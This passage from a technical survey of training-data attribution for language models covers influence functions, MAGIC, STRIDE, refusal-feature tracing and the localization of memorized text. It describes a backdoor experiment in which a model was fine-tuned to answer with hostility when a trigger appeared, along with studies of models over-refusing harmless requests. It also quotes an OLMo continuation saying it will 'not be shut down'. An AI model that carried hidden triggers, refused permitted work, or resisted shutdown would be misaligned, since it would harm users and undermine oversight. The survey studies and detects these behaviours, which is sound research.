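Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, where a wrong calculation looks nothing like an evil opinion but can still make a model worse. It did best on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote for training assistants. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little of the data, though within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%. So the gradients seem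 worth computing mainly when the training text and the resulting behaviour look different.

Kowal and colleagues also ran a small backdoor test, similar to the one the emoji classifiers would have allowed. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter story model to give hostile answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they then looked for features that appeared only after this fine-tuning and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The backdoor examples ranked near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. This result identifies the backdoor examples as a group. The researchers checked the ranking against the known labels and did not retrain the model.

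### Tracing changes in a simple model of refusal

Sparse autoencoder features can also be traced to training data. Chen and colleagues tried this with two features in a Pythia model, one for LaTeX and one for line breaks, and found training text that contained plenty of each. They did not retrain the model to check the result. The weights they suggest using for a feature also have the same problem as a transcoder's, because they belong to the autoencoder and the language model's training never changed them.

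Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoid this difficulty by keeping the autoencoder fixed and measuring how a training step changes the activations of its features. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct decides whether to refuse a request. From an autoencoder with 12,288 features, they kept the 75 whose average activation differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't":

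W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds the feature activations for several thousand prompts, Y the log-probabilities, and W one coefficient per feature. Next, the researchers took a single gradient step on each of 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. Each step changes X, because the model represents the prompts slightly differently, and Y, because the model becomes more or less likely to refuse. They combined the two changes to estimate how the pair would change each coefficient. Because they take only one step from the finished model, the estimate measures how sensitive each coefficient is to further training on that pair.

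This makes side effects visible. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted the coefficient for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected. It also shifted the coefficients for requests about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, and the coefficient for copyright requests towards compliance.

The results depend on how well the regression describes the model, and it describes the model poorly. The researchers converted its predictions into yes-or-no answers and compared them with what the model did. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression was right 69.6% of the time, but always predicting compliance would have been right 68.0% of the time. On a set of harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and answers, it was right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its coefficients can also be misleading. In five of six experiments, activation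 of the feature with the strongest coefficient in favour of refusal was associated with fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the regression compensating for other features. Tracing such a coefficient to training data would explain an artefact of the regression rather than the model's behaviour.

"Tracing Model Outputs to Training Examples through Input-Specific Pruning and Attribution" tested its method by removing fine-tuning pairs that mainly affected unintended features. A numerical rule chose the pairs in one version, while in the other a person reviewed the flagged pairs and decided which to remove. A language model then judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

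| Model | Correct responses | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Pairs removed by rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Pairs removed after review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the full dataset, or nine prompts out of 200. The rule alone gained one prompt. Removing pairs also changed the dataset's size and its balance between refusals and helpful answers, and having fewer refusals in the training data could by itself explain why the model refused fewer harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues used one random seed and had no control that removed random pairs in the same proportions. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that the prompts used to select pairs overlap with those used for evaluation.

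### Recording updates while the model trains

All these methods estimate a training example's effect on a model after training. A developer could instead record how each example changes the weights during training. In an earlier toy experiment, researchers trained three-layer language models on Wikipedia text and saved the change that each passage made to each weight, except those in the large matrices that convert between words and activations. The full log took up 882 gigabytes, but saving only the change from each batch of 20 passages had produced data too noisy to interpret.

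For every training step, the researchers kept the 1,000 largest changes and noted which neurons these affected. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the passages behind each neuron's largest changes. One neuron in the last layer changed sharply when the model trained on passages containing "war". Switching the neuron off often made the model predict "war" instead of another word, so the neuron had apparently been suppressing it. Of the 232 cases in which the model predicted "war" with the neuron on, off or both, switching it off changed the prediction in 130. The neuron's activations had not revealed any special connection to the word.

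The log worked for only a few neurons. It flagged 46, and the researchers could connect 23 of these, all in the last layer, to particular words. They found nothing interpretable for attention heads. Even switching off the "war" neuron changed predictions of "film" about as often as predictions of "war", although the log had not connected the neuron to "film". The researchers did not retrain the model without the passages.

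The final weights contain only the sum of all the changes, so they cannot show how much each example contributed. In the earlier illustration with two weights and two datasets, the log can distinguish the two cases, while the final weights and the mask cannot. In dataset one, which has the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), only (1, 1) can move w₂, and it always moves w₁ by the same amount. Since w₂ goes from 0 to 1, (1, 1) must have contributed exactly 1 to w₁ as well. The contributions of (1, 0) to w₁ therefore add up to zero; it first raises the weight and later lowers it again. In dataset two, where (0, 1) replaces (1, 1), the log would show that all of w₁ came from (1, 0).

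The log does not show how removing an example would change a prediction. In dataset one, it attributes the whole prediction for the input (1, 0) to the example (1, 1), yet retraining without that example leaves the prediction unchanged. The log records a single training run, and removing an example also changes all the later updates.

Logging would also be hard to scale. The researchers estimated that a full log for a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take up about 490 exabytes uncompressed. Their toy models used plain gradient descent, in which each update is close to a sum over examples, but developers usually train large models with optimizers such as Adam. These optimizers rescale every weight's update according to earlier gradients, so their updates are harder to divide among examples.

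### From a reusable component to one output

When an induction head helps a model write "Orchestra" after the second "Amsterdam Baroque", the word comes from the prompt. The XML files and LaTeX that shaped the head during training explain how the model learned to copy, but not why it wrote this particular word, because they would explain any other copied word equally well.

The same distinction applies to the answer "Germany" about the Munich Symphony Orchestra, which the model has to recall from its weights. Some training text presumably helped build general components for recalling facts about named things, and other text supplied the connection between Munich and Germany. Averaging influence on a component over many probe inputs would favour the general text, but someone asking where the answer came from probably wants the passages about Munich.

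One could adapt the method by measuring a head's contribution to a single token in a single prompt, and adding up the scores for all the components in that prompt's circuit. Chen and colleagues' results suggest two problems. Different induction heads share much of their influential text, so unrelated predictions that both involve copying might have nearly the same list of training samples. Deleting 100,000 samples also mostly delayed the formation of the heads they studied, so a retraining test might find no effect on the chosen output at the end of training, even if the ranking correctly identified the samples that helped form the circuit.

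## Testing attribution scores by retraining

An attribution score predicts what a model would have output after training on different data. Researchers can test this prediction by changing the data and retraining, as Chen and colleagues did for attention heads. Testing scores for individual outputs is harder because each prompt has its own influential examples, and retraining separately for every prompt would take too much compute. Researchers therefore usually retrain on random subsets of the data and use the same retrained models to check the scores for many outputs.

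### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers train many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and record the output they care about. They then predict each model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs. It is 1 if the predictions rank the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they do no better than guessing.

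For example, suppose a training set has four passages, A, B, C and D, and a method scores them 4, 2, 1 and 0 for the answer "Germany". Researchers train four models, each on two of the passages.

| Passages used | Sum of scores | Recorded probability of "Germany" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.70 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.75 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.40 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.10 |

The predicted order is right except that the first two models should change places. If d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank, and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

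LDS = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

No other scores could rank all four models correctly. The first two rows require C to score higher than B, and the last two require the opposite. This can happen if A and B are near-copies, so that B adds little when A is already in the training set. The LDS therefore penalizes a method whenever the effects of examples aren't additive, even if its scores are the best possible.

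Researchers remove examples in groups because the effect of a single one usually disappears in noise. Two models trained on the same data give different outputs, since training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Suppose an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and removing an example shifts its average by δ. To make the shift twice as large as its standard error, a researcher needs about

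n = 8σ²/δ²

runs with the example and the same number without it. If δ is a tenth of σ, that means 800 runs of each kind. Removing ten such examples together takes only eight runs of each kind, provided their effects add up.

Noise also limits the LDS. Retrained models can differ for reasons unrelated to the data, and no attribution method can predict those differences, so a low LDS may reflect noisy retraining as well as bad scores. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that every difference between two models comes from the examples removed. The scores then predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data, instead of how models would turn out on average.

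### TRAK, Anthropic's study and TrackStar

Park and colleagues published TRAK, one of the standard methods, in 2023. TRAK treats the model as approximately linear around its trained weights and uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It then averages the scores over several trained models, which reduces noise but makes the scores reflect the training procedure more than any one model.

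Anthropic's study of the same year applied influence functions to much larger models. A small share of the training passages accounted for a large part of the total influence on an output. That share still contained many passages, and the rest of the influence was spread over many more, so a short list of sources would have left out most of it. In the larger models, the influential passages shared fewer words with the prompt. Anthropic did not retrain the models to check the scores. If influence is this widely spread, removing the top ten passages might hardly change an output even when the ranking is right.

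TrackStar (2024) also compresses the gradients. It estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, and scales each gradient to the same length so that a few unusually large ones don't dominate the ranking. Chang and colleagues found that it was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact, but better at finding passages that raise the probability of the answer in a further training step.

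*STRIDE* reports an experiment that separates recognizing a copied text from detecting its effect on the model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on web text that included problems copied from a mathematics benchmark, and it memorized only some of them. AirRep, a method that compares texts using a specially trained encoder, found the copy 89.8% of the time for memorized problems and 94.2% of the time for the others. It was evidently recognizing the same text, not detecting an effect on the model. LoGRA, which uses compressed gradients, found 62.1% of the copies, and adding STRIDE's scores raised this to 74.2%. An auditor who only wants to know whether a benchmark leaked into the data would do better with AirRep.

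### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scores each training example by the derivative of the model's output with respect to the example's weight in the training data. An ordinary influence function estimates this derivative from the finished model, but MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through the training run.

Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and its output is w itself. The loss on an example is half the squared distance from w to a target, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each training step moves w halfway to the target. The model trains once on example A, with a target of 2, which moves w to 1. It then trains once on example B, with a target of 4, which moves w to 2.5.

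Working backwards, we start with the last step, which moved w by 1.5, so B's score is 1.5. Because that step moved w halfway to 4, it also halved any earlier difference in w. A had moved w by 1 and half of this remained, so A's score is 0.5. The predicted output without A is therefore 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and training on B alone does give 2.

The gradient dot product gives A a score of −0.5, which has the wrong sign. The score is negative because w is 2.5 in the finished model, and another step on A would pull it down towards 2. But during training, when w was near 0, A pushed the output up.

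MAGIC's scores are still only a linear approximation. With both examples removed, the predicted output is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the actual output is 0. The approximation gets worse as more examples are removed.

For a real network, Ilyas and Engstrom save some of the run's intermediate states and recompute the others when the backward pass needs them. They tested the method on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions using LoRA. They retrained many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for the image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC, the curvature approximation from Anthropic's study, did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the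 size of the changes almost exactly, while the other two did not get even the order of magnitude right. MAGIC's LDS fell noticeably when the researchers removed as much as 20% of the data.

The comparison probably disadvantages TRAK somewhat, because the test concerns one particular model and TRAK averages over several. But the gap is too large for this to be its main cause.

To use MAGIC, a researcher has to be able to replay the training run exactly, and explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this takes 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. TRAK and EK-FAC are faster when there are many outputs to explain, because their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs. Explaining one output of the eight-billion-parameter model that answers "Germany" would take as much compute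 as several pretraining runs.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight should have roughly proportional effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take some work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there, but the scores then leave out any example's influence during those steps. Both language model experiments involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method would work for something a model learned during pretraining.

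### Errors that build up during training

Cheaper methods also follow the training run but approximate parts of it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where their errors come from. They removed one example from one training step, left the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the resulting change in loss with the estimate. For a step at time t with learning rate η, the standard estimate of the change in an output g is

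change ≈ η ∇g(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

Here θ_t is the model at that step, θ_T is the finished model, and each factor in brackets describes how a later step shrinks or stretches the difference. In the example with one weight, the only later step contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the estimate for A is −0.5, as before.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared it with the original. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects for the two language models they tested.

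| Model and training text | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimizer greatly reduces the error, but what remains can still be large. It comes mainly from treating the effect of removing an example as linear at every step, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps. On two small networks for recognizing handwritten digits, the AdamW formula ranked examples in the final batches almost perfectly, but those in early batches much less accurately.

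This is discouraging for tracing facts that a model learned early in pretraining, because training may continue for hundreds of thousands of steps after the model sees the passage. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual optimizer and so has no mismatch of this kind. MAGIC calculates the curvature exactly, whereas they approximate it. But it also extrapolates linearly, and it requires smoothness to keep the resulting error small.

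### Recovering individual scores from groups

STRIDE, published in June 2026, is designed to avoid retraining and computing gradients over billions of weights. It measures how an output responds to many overlapping groups of training examples, then infers which individual examples would explain those responses.

If exactly one of eight passages, numbered 0 to 7, affects an output, three measurements are enough to identify it. Each measurement tests one group of passages. The first group contains passages 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second contains 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third contains 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the output responds to the first and third groups but not to the second, the passage must be number 5. But passages 1 and 4 together would produce the same pattern, so the method needs more groups if more than one passage matters.

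In general, let y be the list of responses, M a table of ones and zeros showing which examples are in which groups, and v the unknown scores. STRIDE looks for scores that minimize

½‖y − Mv‖² + λΣ|vᵢ|

where the penalty λ pushes most of the scores to zero. The largest experiment used 1,000 groups for about 11.4 million examples, and the researchers calculated that this should suffice if around 50 examples matter for an output. They report that influence was concentrated on few examples in several datasets. Anthropic's results suggest that 50 may be far too few for some outputs.

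STRIDE also doesn't train a new model for each group. It freezes the original model and, for each group, learns a small adjustment to the model's output that makes the group's text more probable while changing predictions on other text as little as possible. This adjustment stands in for training on the group. The training objective also rewards adjustments whose effects are additive, which the LDS rewards too.

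The researchers pretrained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and compared each method's predictions with the results of models trained on 256 subsets of the data. Averaged over 500 test texts, STRIDE's LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179, depending on model size. AirRep scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models, but required too much computation to finish on the largest. LoGRA scored between 0.113 and 0.127, and TF-IDF, which matches words, between 0.084 and 0.095. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model. The researchers estimate 52 hours for LoGRA and 116 for AirRep, partly by extrapolating from incomplete runs. On fine-tuned models the ranking was less consistent, and AirRep scored higher than STRIDE on two of four datasets.

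STRIDE is therefore the best of the methods compared on pretraining, but a correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in the retrained models' ranks. MAGIC's 0.97 is higher partly because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the randomness, fine-tuned existing models and removed 1% of the data, all of which makes an output easier to predict. Nobody has shown accuracy comparable to MAGIC's for a language model trained from scratch.

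### Whether the influential text is relevant

The LDS doesn't show what kind of text a method finds. To establish which text a model needs, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again after removing every sentence they could find with a particular property. They studied four points of English grammar, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

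The results varied widely with the type of item. For each item, the researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one. With the largest training set and the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences had the right property for items about phrases like "There are few cars". For "himself" and "herself" the figure was only 30%, while BM25 scored 100%, presumably because the two versions differ in the very word it matches on. For facts the figure was at most 35%. An influence function using K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest method.

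Sentences without the property were often relevant in another way. Among the top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. Scaling all gradients to the same length probably favours such fragments, because a single name makes up most of their text.

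For 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing the sentences that mention both things a fact connects, along with many that mention just one, lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because removing a city such as Warsaw made it a less likely wrong answer to other questions. The model still got many facts right without any sentence that obviously stated them, so a method that ranks other sentences highly isn't necessarily wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and did not retrain without the sentences that the methods ranked highest.

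Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and tested them on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences covering 15 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by influence, set aside those that directly contained it, and deleted the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. They trained 270 models for this check, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

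For every phenomenon and every model, deleting the selected sentences reduced accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. The reduction was also larger than that from deleting the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. Deleting the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3. The researchers chose the sentences using one set of test pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the result isn't an artefact of particular test sentences.

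Many of the influential sentences contained part of the structure being tested. For example, one pair tests whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" after a long subject containing a relative clause. One influential sentence for this pair, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause. Across the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, influential sentences met a phenomenon's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did.

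This is strong evidence that influence functions can find text that matters as a group, even when the text doesn't contain what a model learned from it. It doesn't show that a sentence with twice the score has twice the effect, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The effects also tended to be largest for phenomena the models had barely learned, and accuracy on one of these was only 31% before any deletion.

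### Copies, distractors and confident predictions

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could learn each fact only from the documents they supplied. In one task, the documents taught that a made-up function always returns a certain value. They then changed one property of the dataset at a time and measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method ranked at the top.

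With one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the question's wording but were about other functions lowered TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

Part of the problem is that the usual training loss hides documents the model has learned well. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

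gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss, and the right side contains the gradient of the negative log-odds. When p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The word that states the fact therefore contributes almost nothing once the model predicts it confidently, for the same reason that examples with zero error have zero influence. Yu and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient with the log-odds gradient. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, so that irrelevant words no longer diluted the result. In one case with 50 documents per fact and distractors, recall for the gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 0.35 with the new gradient alone, to 0.30 with the token selection alone, and to 1.00 with both.

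Recall treats all 50 documents as correct answers, but removing any one of them would probably leave the model's answer unchanged, so a method that gave each a low score might be estimating the effect of removal accurately. The researchers therefore also ran a retraining test on an existing collection of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured how far factual accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, switching to the log-odds gradient raised the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Both changes together raised it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, which suggests that the relevant information is less localized in real documents than in the invented ones. The improvement from changing the gradient is more convincing because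 it appeared in both tests.

Much of the disagreement about BM25 has a similar explanation. It does best when the correct training text is defined as one containing certain words, as with the invented functions. It does worse when researchers delete the text it selects and retrain, as Dai and colleagues did, or take a further training step on that text. Even its poor result on facts in the test by Sindlinger and colleagues came largely from comparing correct and incorrect answers, which reduces the search to the name that differs. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct answer alone.

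Methods can also have similar average results but select different examples. Schoenegger and Roth found only moderate agreement between the full rankings of methods that use the same source of information, such as gradients, and low agreement between methods that use different sources. The pattern depended on the task but was stable across model families. Two methods with the same LDS could therefore trace the same answer to different documents.

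### From a group to one named example

A high LDS is good evidence that adding up the scores predicts the effect of removing a random group of that size. It is much weaker evidence that any particular example's score is right. In the illustration with four passages, swapping the scores of C and D gives sums of 6, 4, 3 and 1. The order is unchanged, so the LDS is still 0.8, even though one set of scores gives C no effect and the other gives D no effect. Testing more subsets would help, but a realistic dataset has millions of examples and researchers can retrain only a few hundred models.

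Even unlimited retraining would leave room for a serious mistake. Imagine 10,000 passages, of which half raise an output by 1 and half lower it by 1, and one more passage that raises it by 10. If a method scores all the small effects correctly but gives the large one a zero, its correlation with the results of removing random groups is about

√(1 − 10² / (10,000 + 10²)) ≈ 0.995

The method would pass the test almost perfectly while missing the most important passage. Removing the highest-ranked examples tests the top of a list better, but it also measures only their combined effect. Accuracy fell when Dai and colleagues deleted 60,000 sentences, but some of those sentences may have had no effect.

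In one example from *STRIDE*, the model OLMo-2-7B was given the beginning "When humans try to shut me down, I will" and continued "not be shut down". The method traced this continuation to a legal text that advises federal contractors on what to do during a government shutdown. The text may have contributed, or the method may have picked up on the shared word. An LDS of 0.17 on much smaller models isn't enough to tell which, and *STRIDE* reports no retraining of OLMo without the text.

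If all randomness is fixed, one extra training run is enough to measure how removing a specific example affects that particular model, though a different starting point might give a different result. If the example has near-copies, removing them too would show whether the output depended on the text they share.

The same retrained models could also test attribution through pruning. They don't depend on the attribution method, so researchers could compute the LDS for attribution scores from the full network, the pruned subnetwork and random masks of the same size without training more models.

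## Searching for known memorized text inside the network

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, a researcher with the training data can usually find the source by searching for it. Memorized text is therefore the most favourable case for attribution through pruning, because the researcher already knows the source and only has to check whether pruning finds the weights that store it. One test is to train a model to memorize a new text by updating only weights chosen in advance, then check whether a pruning method finds those weights. The other is to take a text the model has already memorized, remove the neurons the method selects, and check whether the model can no longer reproduce that text but can still reproduce others.

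Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a benchmark for each test.

### Planting a text and deleting one

For the planting benchmark, the researchers used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models had trained only on older text. The output of an MLP block is a sum over its neurons,

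o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the rest of the model. For each sentence, the researchers picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons and fine-tuned only their vᵢ until the model had memorized the sentence. Because they froze everything else, whatever the model learned from the sentence must be in those neurons. A method's score is its recall, the share of the chosen neurons that it finds.

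For the deletion benchmark, the researchers collected 505 memorized texts for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Given the first 32 tokens of a text, the Pythia models could reproduce the next 48 almost exactly. The researchers set the selected neurons to zero and measured the percentage of these tokens that the model still predicted correctly when given the correct preceding text. They repeated the measurement on the other memorized texts.

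They compared five methods, three of which score each neuron separately. Zero-out removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the text rises. Activations ranks neurons by the size of hᵢvᵢ. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. The other two methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning. Like Edge Pruning, they freeze the model's weights and learn the whole mask at once, here by minimizing

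loss on the target text + λ × penalty for neurons left on

Slimming tends to give most neurons a mask value somewhere between 0 and 1. This is a problem because the test either keeps a neuron or removes it, so the mask was trained under different conditions. Hard Concrete instead draws each mask value at random, from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. It starts from

mask value = S([log(u / (1 − u)) + log m] / β)

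where S is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and m is the adjustable number for that neuron. A small β makes the choice sharper. With m = 3 and β = 0.1, drawing u = 0.6 gives a mask value of practically 1, and drawing u = 0.2 gives about 0.05. The value is above one half in m / (1 + m) of the draws, here 75%. The formula is smooth in m, so gradient descent can adjust this probability. After training, the method selects the neurons with the highest probabilities.

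The table gives results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model when each method selects 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. The planted sentences used 0.1% of the neurons.

| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target text (points) | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
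| Activations | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The learned masks did best at finding planted neurons and at making the model forget memorized text. Chang, Thomason and Jia attribute this to learning the whole mask at once. Results from Zero-out, which chooses the neurons with the largest individual effects, support their explanation. Zero-out was too slow to run on this model, but on the two smaller models in the deletion benchmark, removing the neurons it chose caused less forgetting than removing those chosen by Hard Concrete.

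Hard Concrete found 82.3% of the neurons the researchers had changed, but it could select five times as many neurons as they had changed, so about five in six of its selections were wrong. When it could select only as many neurons as had been changed, it found 46.4% of them, compared with 29.3% for integrated gradients. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the two methods were almost equal, at 56.4% and 53.5%.

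In the table, integrated gradients does less damage to other texts than Hard Concrete, but it also removes less of the target text. When Hard Concrete removed only 0.1% of the neurons, it caused nearly as much forgetting as integrated gradients, 29.2 points, and the other texts lost 3.8 points instead of 4.9. The same comparison favours integrated gradients on the smaller Pythia model, so neither method is consistently better at separating one text from the rest.

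Removing the neurons found for one text can also damage recall of related texts. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons found for one postal address made the model forget other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may be selecting the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. In the second case, even a perfect method could not find a set of neurons that belongs to a single text.

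The neurons were also spread through the network. Removing some from every layer generally caused more forgetting than removing the same number from one layer. The exception was an early layer, where removing neurons also badly damaged performance on the other texts. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later retested several ways of removing memorized text, including methods from these benchmarks, and found that most involve a tradeoff between speed and effectiveness.

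### Needing a neuron and storing a text in it

Removing a neuron can stop a model from reproducing a text even if that neuron doesn't store the text, so the deletion benchmark alone can't show which neurons store it. Suppose a model reproduces a line of poetry only when two neurons are active. Neuron s responds to verse in general and neuron t supplies this particular line, so the score for the line is s × t. Removing either neuron stops the line, but thousands of poems shaped s, and it would probably be much the same if the model had never been trained on this one.

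To show that s is not specific, the other texts must include other poems the model has memorized, since removing s will damage those too. If the other texts are all addresses and software licences, s will look as specific as t. The test can also miss places where a text is stored. If a model stores the text in two places, removing only one has no effect.

The planting benchmark avoids this ambiguity because the researchers know which weights changed. But they confined each text to randomly chosen neurons, a restriction that ordinary training doesn't impose. They also acknowledge that some of the neurons they fine-tuned may not contribute to the memorized sentence. Their results therefore show that a method can find text deliberately stored in particular neurons, but not whether ordinary training stores text that way.

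In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that memorized answers can depend on general mechanisms. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The model could not get these answers by adding, so it had to memorize them. It learned nearly all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

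Early in training, the model gave the correct answer, 5485, even to the examples with wrong labels, and it switched to the memorized answers only later. After the switch, the correct answer was still present inside the network. When the researchers read a prediction for the first digit directly from the second layer, it was correct about half the time and matched the memorized answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, the figures were around 0% and 100%.

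In a second task, a model answered questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this kind, it must first identify Adam's mentor, Drew. When the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the model's activations, memorized wrong answers also became less probable, even though a model that has memorized an answer to the whole question doesn't need to identify Drew. The circuits for correct answers appeared to be contained within the circuits for memorized ones.

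A pruning method could correctly include the part that identifies Drew in the circuit for a memorized answer, even though the model learned about Drew from other sentences and not from the example with the wrong answer. Du and colleagues' models had only four and eight layers and memorized wrong labels rather than long passages, so language models may store verbatim text differently. Still, in this experiment, a part needed for a memorized output was clearly not specific to the example that taught the model that output.

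### Giving memorized text its own neurons

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) investigated why removing memorized text often harms a model's general ability. They trained a medium-sized GPT model on 20,000 children's stories and 100 others repeated 128 times each. In another version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. Integrated gradients removed the random tokens effectively but was much less effective on the natural stories. Pruning worked poorly on both. Removing the natural stories also damaged the model's predictions on new text more than removing the random tokens did.

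A likely reason is that a model that has learned ordinary English can already predict much of a natural story. It can memorize the story by adjusting mechanisms it also uses for other stories, whereas it has no such mechanisms to reuse for random tokens. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network under certain assumptions, that gradient descent does not reach the solution in which memorization stays separate from general features.

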